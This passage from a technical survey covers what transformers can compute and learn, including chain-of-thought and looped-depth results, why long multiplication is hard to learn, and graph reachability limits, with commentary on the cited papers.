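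*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) extended this division to all finite automata, which are machines that read symbols in order and are always in one of a fixed number of states. If an automaton is "solvable", which roughly means that it contains nothing like the five-object problem, a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce it. No fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width and logarithmic precision can reproduce an automaton that isn't solvable, unless TC0 equals NC1.

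### How written steps remove the obstacle

Suppose the model writes the order of the objects after each move (DBCAE, DBAEC and so on). A fixed number of layers is enough to produce each new order. Attention retrieves the previous order and the next move, and the feed-forward part looks up the result in a table of 120 × 120 entries. The upper bound still applies to each pass, but the model now makes n passes for n moves, each starting from the previous result.

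*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the first proofs of this kind. It covers evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with every number replaced by its remainder modulo a prime so that it fits in one token. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly. But a five-layer transformer can evaluate an expression by rewriting it repeatedly, carrying out one operation each time, and a four-layer transformer can solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time. The vectors in both constructions stay the same length as the problem grows.

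They also proved that a transformer of constant size can carry out dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into a table of subproblems and computes each entry from a few earlier ones. Dynamic programming can compute edit distance, for example, which is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The transformer writes the table entry by entry. The theorem requires that the table have polynomial size and that a small network can approximate the rules for computing its entries.

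The paper's matching impossibility result is about deciding whether a string fits a context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates nested expressions. The paper calls this problem P-complete (as hard as anything solvable in polynomial time), which is correct if the grammar is part of the input. But the theorem concerns a single fixed grammar, and circuits of logarithmic depth have been known since the 1980s to solve that case. The impossibility result still holds under the stronger assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, because a fixed context-free grammar can generate exactly the true formulas.

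*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generalised the constructions to any circuit, with the model writing one token per gate. For example, in (1 OR 0) AND NOT (0 AND 1), the inputs occupy positions 1 to 4. Token 5 is the OR of positions 1 and 2, token 6 the AND of 3 and 4, token 7 the NOT of 6, and token 8 the AND of 5 and 7, so the model writes 1, 0, 1, 1. The positional encoding stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs, attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward part computes the gate. This takes a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per number and vectors of length about log n, where n is the input length. Since the positional encoding contains the circuit, the network may differ for each input length.

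The proof that tracking five objects requires written steps assumes TC0 ≠ NC1, but Li and colleagues also proved a separation that doesn't depend on a conjecture. A transformer that uses a fixed number of bits per number cannot compute the parity of n bits in a single pass, but one with the same precision can do it by writing n tokens.

### Experiments with and without the steps

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations, edit distance and the longest increasing subsequence of a list, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer networks trained on worked steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while networks with three to five layers trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. A network trained on worked expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

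However, the theorem does not explain the failures. It rules out direct answers only beyond some unspecified length, and the expressions in the main comparison had four to six operators. Worked steps also supply many more labels per example, which makes learning easier regardless of what the network can express.

Li and colleagues tested whether the chain helps only by providing extra labels during training. One group of networks wrote the partial results as a chain. Another had to output the same results in a single pass, one at each input position, and couldn't read them back. On five-object rearrangements, only the networks with the chain did well. Accuracy without it was mostly about 20%, which is chance for five options. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks with the extra labels did well at moderate lengths, though the chain was better on long inputs. This pattern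 matches the theory and shows that the chain's advantage comes from more than extra labels. The advantage was greatest in networks with few layers.

### Shortcuts through depth

A deeper network can combine moves in pairs, as in the method with many processors. Each position holds the combined effect of two moves after one round, four after two rounds, and so on. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer whose depth grows with log n can reproduce any finite automaton this way, though their construction needs different weights for each input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction in which the same weights work at every length. It runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. If the layers may all be different, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 are enough.

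That formula guarantees that a network with 32 layers can follow 64 moves, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they ignore the rounding in their formula. Writing out the steps takes far more passes, one per move, but it works at any length without extra layers.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) constructs a transformer that evaluates one level of a formula's tree per layer. Every node's vector contains its own identifier, its parent's identifier and its depth, so all the deepest operations can find their inputs at the same time. A balanced formula of n symbols therefore takes about log₂ n layers, while a lopsided one takes many more unless it is rearranged first. The paper also gives a chain-of-thought solution with n tokens, whereas Feng and colleagues' chain for arithmetic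 needs on the order of n² because it copies out the rest of the expression at every step.

Trained networks do find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols and labelling the state after every symbol. For every automaton, including the five-object one, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same kind. However, training was unstable and the shortcuts were brittle. Networks trained on parity with equal shares of ones and zeros got worse when the proportions changed, apparently because they counted the ones and had rarely seen the new counts. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network stayed perfectly accurate in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote out its states and gave more attention to recent tokens.

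Merrill and Sabharwal measured how far each extra layer goes. They trained networks on 100 million sequences of even rearrangements, meaning those made up of an even number of swaps, and recorded the greatest length at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. With vectors of length 512, the relation between the number of layers d and this length n was close to

d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, 6 layers handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Their construction, which is correct on every input, guarantees only 16 moves for 24 layers. The trained network handles far more, though it is correct only on most inputs. Making the vectors longer helped far less than adding layers. In a six-layer network, going from 128 to 1,024 entries raised the number of moves from about 9 to about 30. The theory predicts a large difference between the two effects, but four vector lengths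 are too few to establish the exact form of the curve.

To find out what such networks compute internally, Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They changed the first move in a sequence, restored part of the network's original internal vectors, and checked whether the original answer came back. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the vectors in each layer. In some models, each layer roughly doubled the number of moves combined at each position, as in the pairwise method. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the rest by a similar pairwise method. No model showed signs of following the objects one move at a time or of using the fixed-depth method that exists for three objects.

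Chance had a large effect on which method a model learned, and models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different ones. Both kinds of model were perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but those that used only the pairwise method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Transformers usually fail at parity, but some of these models learned it, probably because training scored the state after every move, so the short beginnings of sequences provided easy cases to learn from. The tests can rule out methods but cannot prove that a model uses a particular one, and it is unknown whether language models track events in ordinary text in the same way.

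Recurrent networks need no shortcut for the swaps, because they can store the current order and update it after each swap. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) found that a state-space model, a relative of recurrent networks that is easier to run in parallel, also learned the task with one layer once its update rule could depend on the input. Formulas are harder for recurrent networks, which must remember unfinished operations. For a class of tree-shaped questions that includes formulas, Yehudai and colleagues proved that the memory must grow with the problem's size, n. Storing about log n numbers suffices if the parts arrive in a favourable order, but a bad order requires about n.

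### Loops and latent thought

Looping means running the same block of layers several times. It adds depth without more weights, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. In a related method, the model feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Researchers call both methods latent thought because the intermediate results never appear as text.

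*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares loops with written steps. A loop can evaluate all the gates at one level of a circuit together, while a written token evaluates one gate, so the number of loops needed grows with the circuit's depth and the number of tokens with its size. With about log n loops and vectors of polynomial length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the counterpart of TC0 for circuits of logarithmic depth. Tracking swaps and evaluating formulas are both in TC1. With log n written tokens instead, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, because a TC0 circuit can check every possible chain of that length in parallel.

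On sequences of 64 rearrangements, a looped transformer was right 0.8% of the time with four loops, the rate expected from guessing among 120 possible orders, and 100% of the time with six loops, which is log₂ 64. A transformer that wrote out its steps also scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. On arithmetic, four loops scored 99.4% and 64 written steps scored 82.5%. On edit distance, 64 written steps scored 94.8% and eight loops, the most tested, scored 90.7%.

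Comparing step counts favours loops, because each loop recomputes every position while each written step adds only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step still take similar time on parallel hardware. Their general construction also needs vectors whose length matches the size of the circuit. Polynomially many written steps can solve any problem in P with only short vectors, and it is widely believed that no polylogarithmic number of loops can match that.

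A model that writes out its steps can also sample its tokens at random, so it can try random settings of a formula's variables to estimate how many settings satisfy the formula. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no randomness between output tokens. If some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones, a model with a written chain can approximate quantities that latent thought cannot. This advantage comes from the definition, however, and adding random noise to the hidden vectors might remove it.

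The two approaches can also be combined. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a transformer that runs L loops for each token it writes and needs L times fewer tokens to simulate a computer. The text it writes records only every L-th step, so its length does not measure how much sequential work the network did. The construction assumes that the network's memory starts with the right values, and Zhou and Lu report no experiments. They suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because ordinary text provides no labels for the hidden steps.

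### Blank tokens

Padding means appending blank tokens to the input. The blanks are known in advance, so the network can process them all in parallel, and each one provides extra room for calculation. Suppose a problem depends on how many of the n³ triples of positions in an input of length n satisfy some condition. Attention between n positions can't examine that many triples in a fixed number of layers. With n³ blanks, the network can use one for each triple. At each blank, it computes the three positions from the blank's place in the sequence, looks up their symbols and checks the condition. Another layer then counts the results.

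Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, used this idea to prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof uses a form of hard attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended the result to softmax attention, provided the weights may depend on the input length in an easily computed way. Longer vectors do not change the class, but using a fixed number of bits per number shrinks it to AC0.

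Blanks are therefore weaker than written steps. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of blanks lets a fixed-depth transformer follow five objects or evaluate every formula, because blanks do not carry a result from one step to the next. Li and colleagues suggest this explains why, in an earlier experiment, a language model that wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning did no better than when it answered directly. With about log n loops, a polynomial number of blanks yields exactly TC1, which is enough for both problems. Merrill and Sabharwal report that practical attempts to use blanks alone have had mixed results, and they suggest testing blanks together with loops on hard reasoning tasks.

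## Long multiplication

Unlike tracking swaps, multiplying two long numbers is known to be in TC0, because the school method only has to add up many one-digit products. Transformers are still notoriously bad at it. One explanation is that ordinary training does not find the solution, and another is that a line of text is the wrong layout for the problem.

### Partial products and carries

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. The total for position k of the answer collects every one-digit product whose positions add up to k, plus the carry from the position before:

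t_k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The output digit c_k is the last digit of t_k, and the remaining digits of t_k are the next carry. For 347 × 682:

| Position | One-digit products | Carry in | Total | Output digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×2 = 64 | 1 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 7×6 + 4×8 + 3×2 = 80 | 6 | 86 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×6 + 3×8 = 48 | 8 | 56 | 6 |
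| 4 | 3×6 = 18 | 5 | 23 | 3 |
| 5 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The product of 347 and 682 is 236,654. Its last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Counting positions from 0 at the right, the digit at position 2 depends directly on all six input digits, and the digit at position 3 depends directly on four and on the other two through the carry. Changing 347 to 348 gives 237,336, which differs from the original answer in every digit except the first two. In a four-digit by four-digit product, the digit at position 3 depends on all eight input digits, through four products in its own column and six more that affect it through carries.

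Multiplication can also be used to compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones. For example, 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. In longer strings, zeros between the digits keep the carries from interfering. Multiplication is therefore outside AC0, and it also has the sharp minima that make parity hard to learn. Theorists have proved that transformers with hard attention need a minimum number of written steps to multiply.

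### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of these failures, represented each multiplication as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from each value to those computed from it. For 7 × 49, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the digit 3 and the carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28 plus the carry gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The graph grows quickly with the number of digits. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones.

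Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million products of up to three by three and four by two digits. It did well on new products of those sizes and very badly on larger ones. Training it on written-out calculation steps gave the same result. Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after their training accuracy has levelled off, so they kept one run going for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000. It never improved on the larger products.

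Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match familiar pieces of calculation instead of carrying out the procedure. When the model was right, the intermediate calculations behind its answer had appeared in the training data more often than when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because small calculations are both more common and easier. In four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed worked steps that contained at least one error. This is stronger evidence, because a model that gets the right answer from wrong steps cannot have relied on those steps. Failure on longer numbers doesn't show that the model lacked a procedure for the lengths it had practised, and the researchers could not look inside GPT-3 to check. They also argued that small errors multiply over a long procedure, but that is true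 of any method.

The measurements show which digits a model can guess without calculating. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the answer, and their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. For the answer's second and second-to-last digits, the best pair of input digits removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty.

### One architecture, two ways of training

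Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained networks small enough to analyze in detail. Each had two layers with four heads and learned from the same 80,800 four-digit by four-digit products, about a thousandth of all possible ones, with the digits written from last to first. One network, trained only on questions and answers, got about 81% of the individual digits right but under 1% of the products. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

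The second network was first trained on problems with worked steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 + 360 and the running total 408. In longer problems, a new running total follows each additional partial product. After every pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until the answer came straight after the question. Deng and colleagues (2024) devised this method, which they call implicit chain of thought. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any steps. The two networks have the same architecture, so the first one's failure is a problem of learnability, not expressivity.

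The successful network spreads the calculation over its two layers in a pattern that Bai and colleagues call an attention tree. To produce c_2, the hundreds digit, it needs the products a_2×b_0, a_1×b_1 and a_0×b_2, plus a_1×b_0, a_0×b_1 and a_0×b_0 for the carry.

1. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each factor, and the pair differs from position to position. At the position of b_2, for instance, one head attends to a_1 and b_1 and another to a_0 and b_2. The position now stores information about both products.
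2. In the second layer, when the network is about to write c_2, two heads attend to six earlier positions. Among them, these positions hold at least five of the six products. How a_0×b_0 gets there is unclear, but it hardly affects c_2.

The computation of c_2 forms a tree, with c_2 as the root, the storage positions as the branches and the input digits as the leaves. The other output digits have similar trees.

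An attention head that attends to two digits averages them rather than multiplying them. If it gives the two digits unequal weights, each of the hundred possible pairs produces a different average, and later parts of the network can work out the product from that. In the final layer of the network that learned to multiply, the ten digits lie at the corners of a prism with pentagonal ends. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and the edges between the pentagons join digits that differ by 5. This arrangement is convenient for arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. The final layer of the network that failed to learn has no visible pattern.

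Bai and colleagues also swapped single input digits and recorded how much each output digit's score changed. In the failed network, the scores of the middle output digits did not change when some of the inputs they depend on were swapped. That network learned output digits c_0, c_1 and c_7 first and c_2 later, but never learned c_3 to c_6, even after 60 passes. This is roughly the order that the measurements in *Faith and Fate* suggest, since the digits at the ends can be guessed from few inputs.

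To fix this, they added a second term to the loss. It penalised the squared error of a linear readout that predicted the column total t_k at each output position from two of the second layer's heads. A two-layer network trained this way reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It learned the digits from the ends inwards, with c_5 last, and formed a similar attention tree. The added term probably works because t_k rises with every product in its column, so each input digit correlates with t_k separately, as each bit in a list does with the list's majority. Keeping only the last digit of t_k removes most of that correlation, much as taking the parity of a list does.

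A model that does write its steps can fail at the same place. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that learned to write correct partial products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, and then had to add as many as nine of them at once. It got no multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. The lack of a running total seems a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, a lack of depth, which the two-layer network above makes doubtful.

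The extra loss requires someone to know the useful intermediate value in advance, as Bai and colleagues concede. Ordinary training does not always fail, either. Yang and colleagues (2023) reached 95% with a two-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues present this result as a plateau, but it is far above 1%. Qiu and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes to the training, such as starting with short problems and reversing the order of the output.

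### Multiplication on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication appears to need distant digits only because researchers present it as a line of symbols to a network that must answer in a fixed number of layers. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

Wei puts binary numbers on a grid, with the product a_i × b_j in row i and column j. Each step then applies two rules. Values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left, so a_i × b_j ends up in row i + j of the first column. In the first column, a cell that holds 2 or more keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry down to the next row. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the first column, read from the top, goes through these states:

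101000 → 111100 → 112110 → 110210 → 110020 → 110001

The top row is the lowest place, so the result is 100011 in binary, which is 35.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based only on nearby cells. Wei trained a 321-parameter network to act as the rule for multiplication, using random intermediate states from problems of 2 to 6 bits and the correct next state for each. Training took 15 seconds. Rounding to whole numbers after every step keeps small errors from building up. The automaton correctly multiplied every random pair tested, at every length up to 4,096 bits, which took 4,106 steps. The test used 50 pairs at lengths above 16 bits.

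Five other networks received the same grid and training, including three transformers of 6,625 parameters with different positional encodings. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly, but that accuracy fell to 0% beyond the training lengths when they applied their rule repeatedly. The claim about single steps cannot be right for all of them. One network processed each cell in isolation and one transformer had no positional encoding, so neither could determine which values would arrive from neighboring cells. Wei attributes the failure on larger grids to softmax, which divides attention among all the cells, so that weights learned on a small grid change on a large one. That is plausible, but tests of tiny transformers with one training recipe are little evidence about transformers in general.

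### Whether the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is partly about what "long-range" means. Bai and colleagues mean that a middle digit of the answer depends on distant input digits, which is true however the problem is written. For example, replacing 347 with 348 changes the thousands digit of the product. Wei does not count a dependence as long-range if the information travels one cell at a time. Moving information this way takes the automaton about n steps for n bits, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers in a single pass.

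Bai and colleagues tested decimal numbers of one fixed length, whereas Wei tested whether a rule learned on short binary numbers works on long ones. Wei's grid starts with all the one-digit products computed, and the training supplies every intermediate state. The successful networks in both papers therefore learned from intermediate results, while the network that never got beyond 1% accuracy was trained only on the answers.

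The two papers disagree about the cause of the failures, and neither one's evidence fits the claim that the one-dimensional layout is to blame. The second network of Bai and colleagues reads an ordinary line of digits and is always right, while the transformers that Wei tested had the grid and failed. Wei would reply that layout and architecture matter only in combination, but it is simpler to suppose that there are two obstacles. At a fixed length, training needs a signal about the intermediate totals. At greater lengths, the network also needs a rule that stays the same as the problem grows and that it can repeat as often as necessary. Having a transformer write out the grid's steps as a chain of thought would test the second idea, but neither paper tried this.

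Layout causes trouble for large models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that every frontier model they tested became significantly less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer, and that misaligned digits were one of the main errors. Addition has no partial products, but digits that belong in the same column are still far apart in a line of text.

### Current models, with and without tools

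Results for current models depend heavily on whether they may write out their working. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for only the answer. It was right on every product of two numbers up to 126 and made its first mistake at 127 × 82, where it got the middle digit wrong, giving 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato also tested seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99, and accuracy rose from 55% in the smallest to 98.6% in the largest. In the smallest model, accuracy was weakly correlated (0.27) with how often the problem's numbers occur in a large collection of web text. In the two largest, the correlation was about 0.04. The claim in *Faith and Fate* that models rely on familiar patterns therefore seems to fit small models better than large ones.

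Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit to three by four. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models got between 25% and 61% right, and generally did worse on problems with more carries. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits matched the correct digit in being even or odd, against about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests a faulty carry. A network that keeps even and odd digits apart, as the pentagons described above do, might be expected to make the errors seen in the tens column. But the Llama and Gemma models did not make errors of this kind, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal vectors.

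Without tools, many models still become much less accurate as multiplication problems get larger. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures a problem's size as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, which is 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero. The best models do far better when they can work through a problem. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered seven problems correctly five times out of five, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that problem in May 2025, but the earlier test compared answers with a rounded value and may have marked correct ones wrong. The test is also very small, and models may have memorised the answer to the hardest problem because its two numbers are so well known.

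Most models can multiply long numbers accurately with a calculator. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits. Without a calculator, most of the open models were rarely right. When they could choose to use one, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99% and two Qwen3 models scored 95% and 100%. Mistral 3.1 used it on only 56% of the problems and scored 35%. Llama-3.2-3B used it every time and got every answer wrong, so it must have been entering the problem incorrectly or mishandling the result. The scores without a calculator are weak evidence of how well models multiply when they write out the steps, because each answer was limited to 512 tokens. Squaring a 22-digit number, the average length in the test, takes 484 one-digit products before any adding.

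## Finding a path in a network

A graph is a network of points joined by links. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a chain of links leads from one given point to another. If the links are one-way, this is a simple model of chained deduction. For example, the rules "if the pump fails, the tank empties" and "if the tank empties, the alarm sounds" form a graph in which each statement is a point and each rule is a link. A path leads from "the pump fails" to "the alarm sounds", so a failed pump sets off the alarm. When several links leave the same point, finding a proof means choosing the right one.

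Long multiplication is in TC0, but reachability probably is not. A simple conversion turns every problem in NC1 into a reachability problem, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability in a single pass for graphs of every size. A transformer would then need either more layers for larger graphs or a written chain of thought. Theorists have worked out roughly how much of each it needs, but training adds other difficulties.

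### One large cycle or two small ones

In many graphs, a model can guess whether two points are connected without finding a path. For example, two points that each have many links are usually connected. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) designed a task that rules out such guesses. Each graph has 2n points, and its links form either one cycle through all of them or two separate cycles of n points each. The model must decide whether two marked points are connected. The points are either n links apart in the single cycle or in different cycles. Both kinds of graph have 2n links, and every point has exactly two.

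With n = 3, the choice is between a hexagon and two triangles. Of the 15 possible pairs of links, 6 share a point in either network, so a sample of two links doesn't help. A sample of three can, because 2 of the 20 possible triples form a triangle in the two-triangle network and none do in the hexagon. In general, samples of n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so any method that beats guessing has to combine at least n links.

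### Attention as communication between machines

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies how many layers reachability takes by comparing transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of computer clusters. The input has N words, and each machine can hold only s of them, where s is about N^δ for some δ below 1. In each round, every machine can compute any function of the words in its memory and send messages to other machines, but it can't send or receive more than s words. A method's complexity is the number of rounds it takes.

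In the comparison, each position in the transformer is a machine, its vector is the machine's memory, and an attention layer is a round of messages. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any method that takes R rounds. Delivering the messages is the hard part of the proof, because an attention head returns an average and the receiver needs the separate messages. Each sender therefore puts several copies of its message at scattered places in a long, mostly empty vector. Some copies collide in the average, but enough survive for the receiver to reconstruct every message. This requires vectors of length about s⁴, so the theorem is useful only if s is below N^(1/4), since with longer vectors one position could hold the whole input.

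The cycle task shows why a logarithmic number of rounds is enough. Suppose the links point around each cycle and each point has its own machine. The machine stores the names of the next and previous points, and the smallest name it has found so far, which at first is its own. In each round, it exchanges this information with the two machines whose names it has stored. After one round it has the names of the points two steps away in each direction, and after two rounds those four steps away, together with the smallest name on the stretch ahead. After about log₂ 2n rounds, or 20 for a cycle of a million points, that stretch covers the whole cycle. The marked points are connected exactly when their machines hold the same smallest name.

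In other graphs, a point may have too many others nearby for one machine to store them all. Coy and Czumaj (2022) found a more elaborate method that handles these graphs in about log D rounds, where D is the largest distance between any two connected points. A transformer with about log D layers can therefore find the connected parts of a graph, using vectors much shorter than the input.

Fewer layers are probably not enough. Sanford and colleagues also proved the converse, that machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. Computer scientists conjecture that no method can distinguish one cycle from two in fewer than about log N rounds. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that, if they are right, a shallower transformer needs either vectors whose length grows in proportion to the input or more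 than polynomially many blank tokens. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) examines how long the vectors must be if the number of layers is fixed. Counting each point's links takes vectors of constant length, while computing an arbitrary function of the graph takes vectors whose length grows with the square of the number of points.

Sanford and colleagues assume that the parts of the network that work on a single position can compute any function. This strengthens their lower bound but makes their constructions optimistic, since a real feed-forward layer might be too small for the calculation.

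### How far L layers can reach

We can say exactly how far each layer of a simplified transformer extends the search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that has no feed-forward part and whose layers append their outputs to the vectors instead of adding them. The network's links run both ways, and the input is a table A with a row and a column for each of the n points. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if i and j are linked or are the same point, and 0 otherwise. The same entry of the power A^k is positive exactly when j is at most k links from i.

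The vectors start as the two blocks h = [I, A], where I is the table with 1s on the diagonal only. A layer computes

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero and W contains the trained weights. If W is the identity, the scores h hᵀ are I + A², and multiplying them by h gives [I + A², A + A³]. One layer therefore extends the reach from one link to three. Each further layer triples it again, so L layers reach a distance of 3^L.

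On a chain of points numbered from 0, point 0 starts with the set {0, 1} and point 2 with {1, 2, 3}. The sets overlap at 1, so point 0 attends to point 2 and receives its set, which extends to point 3. In the next layer, the sets of points 0 and 6 overlap at 3, so point 0 receives point 6's set, which extends to point 9.

Ye and colleagues proved that no other choice of non-negative weights does better. Either the network at some stage marks two unconnected points as connected, in which case one can build a graph that contains the same mistake, or it never carries information further than 3^L links. In both cases, it fails on some graph in which two connected points are 3^L + 1 links apart. For two layers, that distance is 10, and a graph of 23 points is large enough for the network to fail.

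Trained networks closely matched this result, although their weights were free to become negative. Two-layer networks on graphs of 24 points were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks on graphs of 64 points were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable at greater distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit as its simplified counterpart. The vectors in these networks have more entries than the graph has points, so the conjecture about cycles does not apply. The limit comes instead from what this kind of attention can do without a feed-forward part.

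Trained transformers do not always use their depth so well. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer that could find a path of N links only if it ran at least N loops. With one loop fewer, accuracy fell to chance. After training on paths of up to 5 links, the model had perfect accuracy on paths of up to 8 links but failed abruptly at 10, though a wider model succeeded at 10.

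### Globality

A transformer deep enough to solve the cycle task can still fail to learn it. Abbe and colleagues trained models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters with 512 new graphs at every step. The number of training steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n, and the smallest model failed within 100,000 steps once the cycles had 7 points. But on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, apparently by relying on the number of links at each point.

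They explain the difference with a measure called the globality degree, the smallest number k of input tokens that together carry some information about the answer when the model also has the total count of each token. The information can be very slight, as long as it is at least 1/n^c bits for some constant c. The parity of k hidden bits has globality k if k is at most half the length of the string, because any k − 1 of the bits are useless. The cycle task has a globality of at least n, since samples of n − 1 links look the same in both cases.

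Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved part of this for a variant with either one cycle of 3n points or three cycles of n, where gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps does not do noticeably better than guessing. The theorem covers transformers of any polynomial size, including those with enough layers to represent the solution, so the result is only about learnability. It assumes random positional encodings and attention to the whole input in both directions. Abbe and colleagues expect that better positional encodings could make some high-globality problems learnable.

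Globality also depends on which examples the model receives. In the cycle task, any connected pair of points the model is asked about is n links apart. In the graphs of Ye and colleagues, the model has to classify every pair, including many neighbours, and these close pairs provide local clues from which training can start.

### Written steps that generalise

Extra tokens remove the barrier only if the model is trained on what to write in them. Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to show that a model still fails if it can write intermediate tokens but learns only from the final answer. They then trained models to write out the path from the first marked point. If the links lead from a to x, from x to q and from q back to a, the model writes a, x, q, a and then 0, because it has returned to the start without meeting the other marked point. Each step has a globality of 3, because the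 next point depends on the current one and a single link, and a fixed place in the list contains the right link often enough to provide a clue. With these steps, transformers learned the cycle task easily.

Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 points in which the written path had 6 steps. The model was perfect on graphs of this kind but failed on graphs of the same size with 12-step paths, so it had not learned a method that worked over other distances.

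Their remedy is an "inductive scratchpad". When the model writes the next step, it can attend only to the question and the latest step, and the positions are renumbered as if that step came directly after the question. The twelfth step then looks just like the second, and the model trained on 6 steps also managed 12. The method helps with parity too, where transformers trained on up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55, and with addition, where they went from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format. In each case, a person had to know a suitable step-by-step method and write training examples that followed it.

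### Choosing the training graphs

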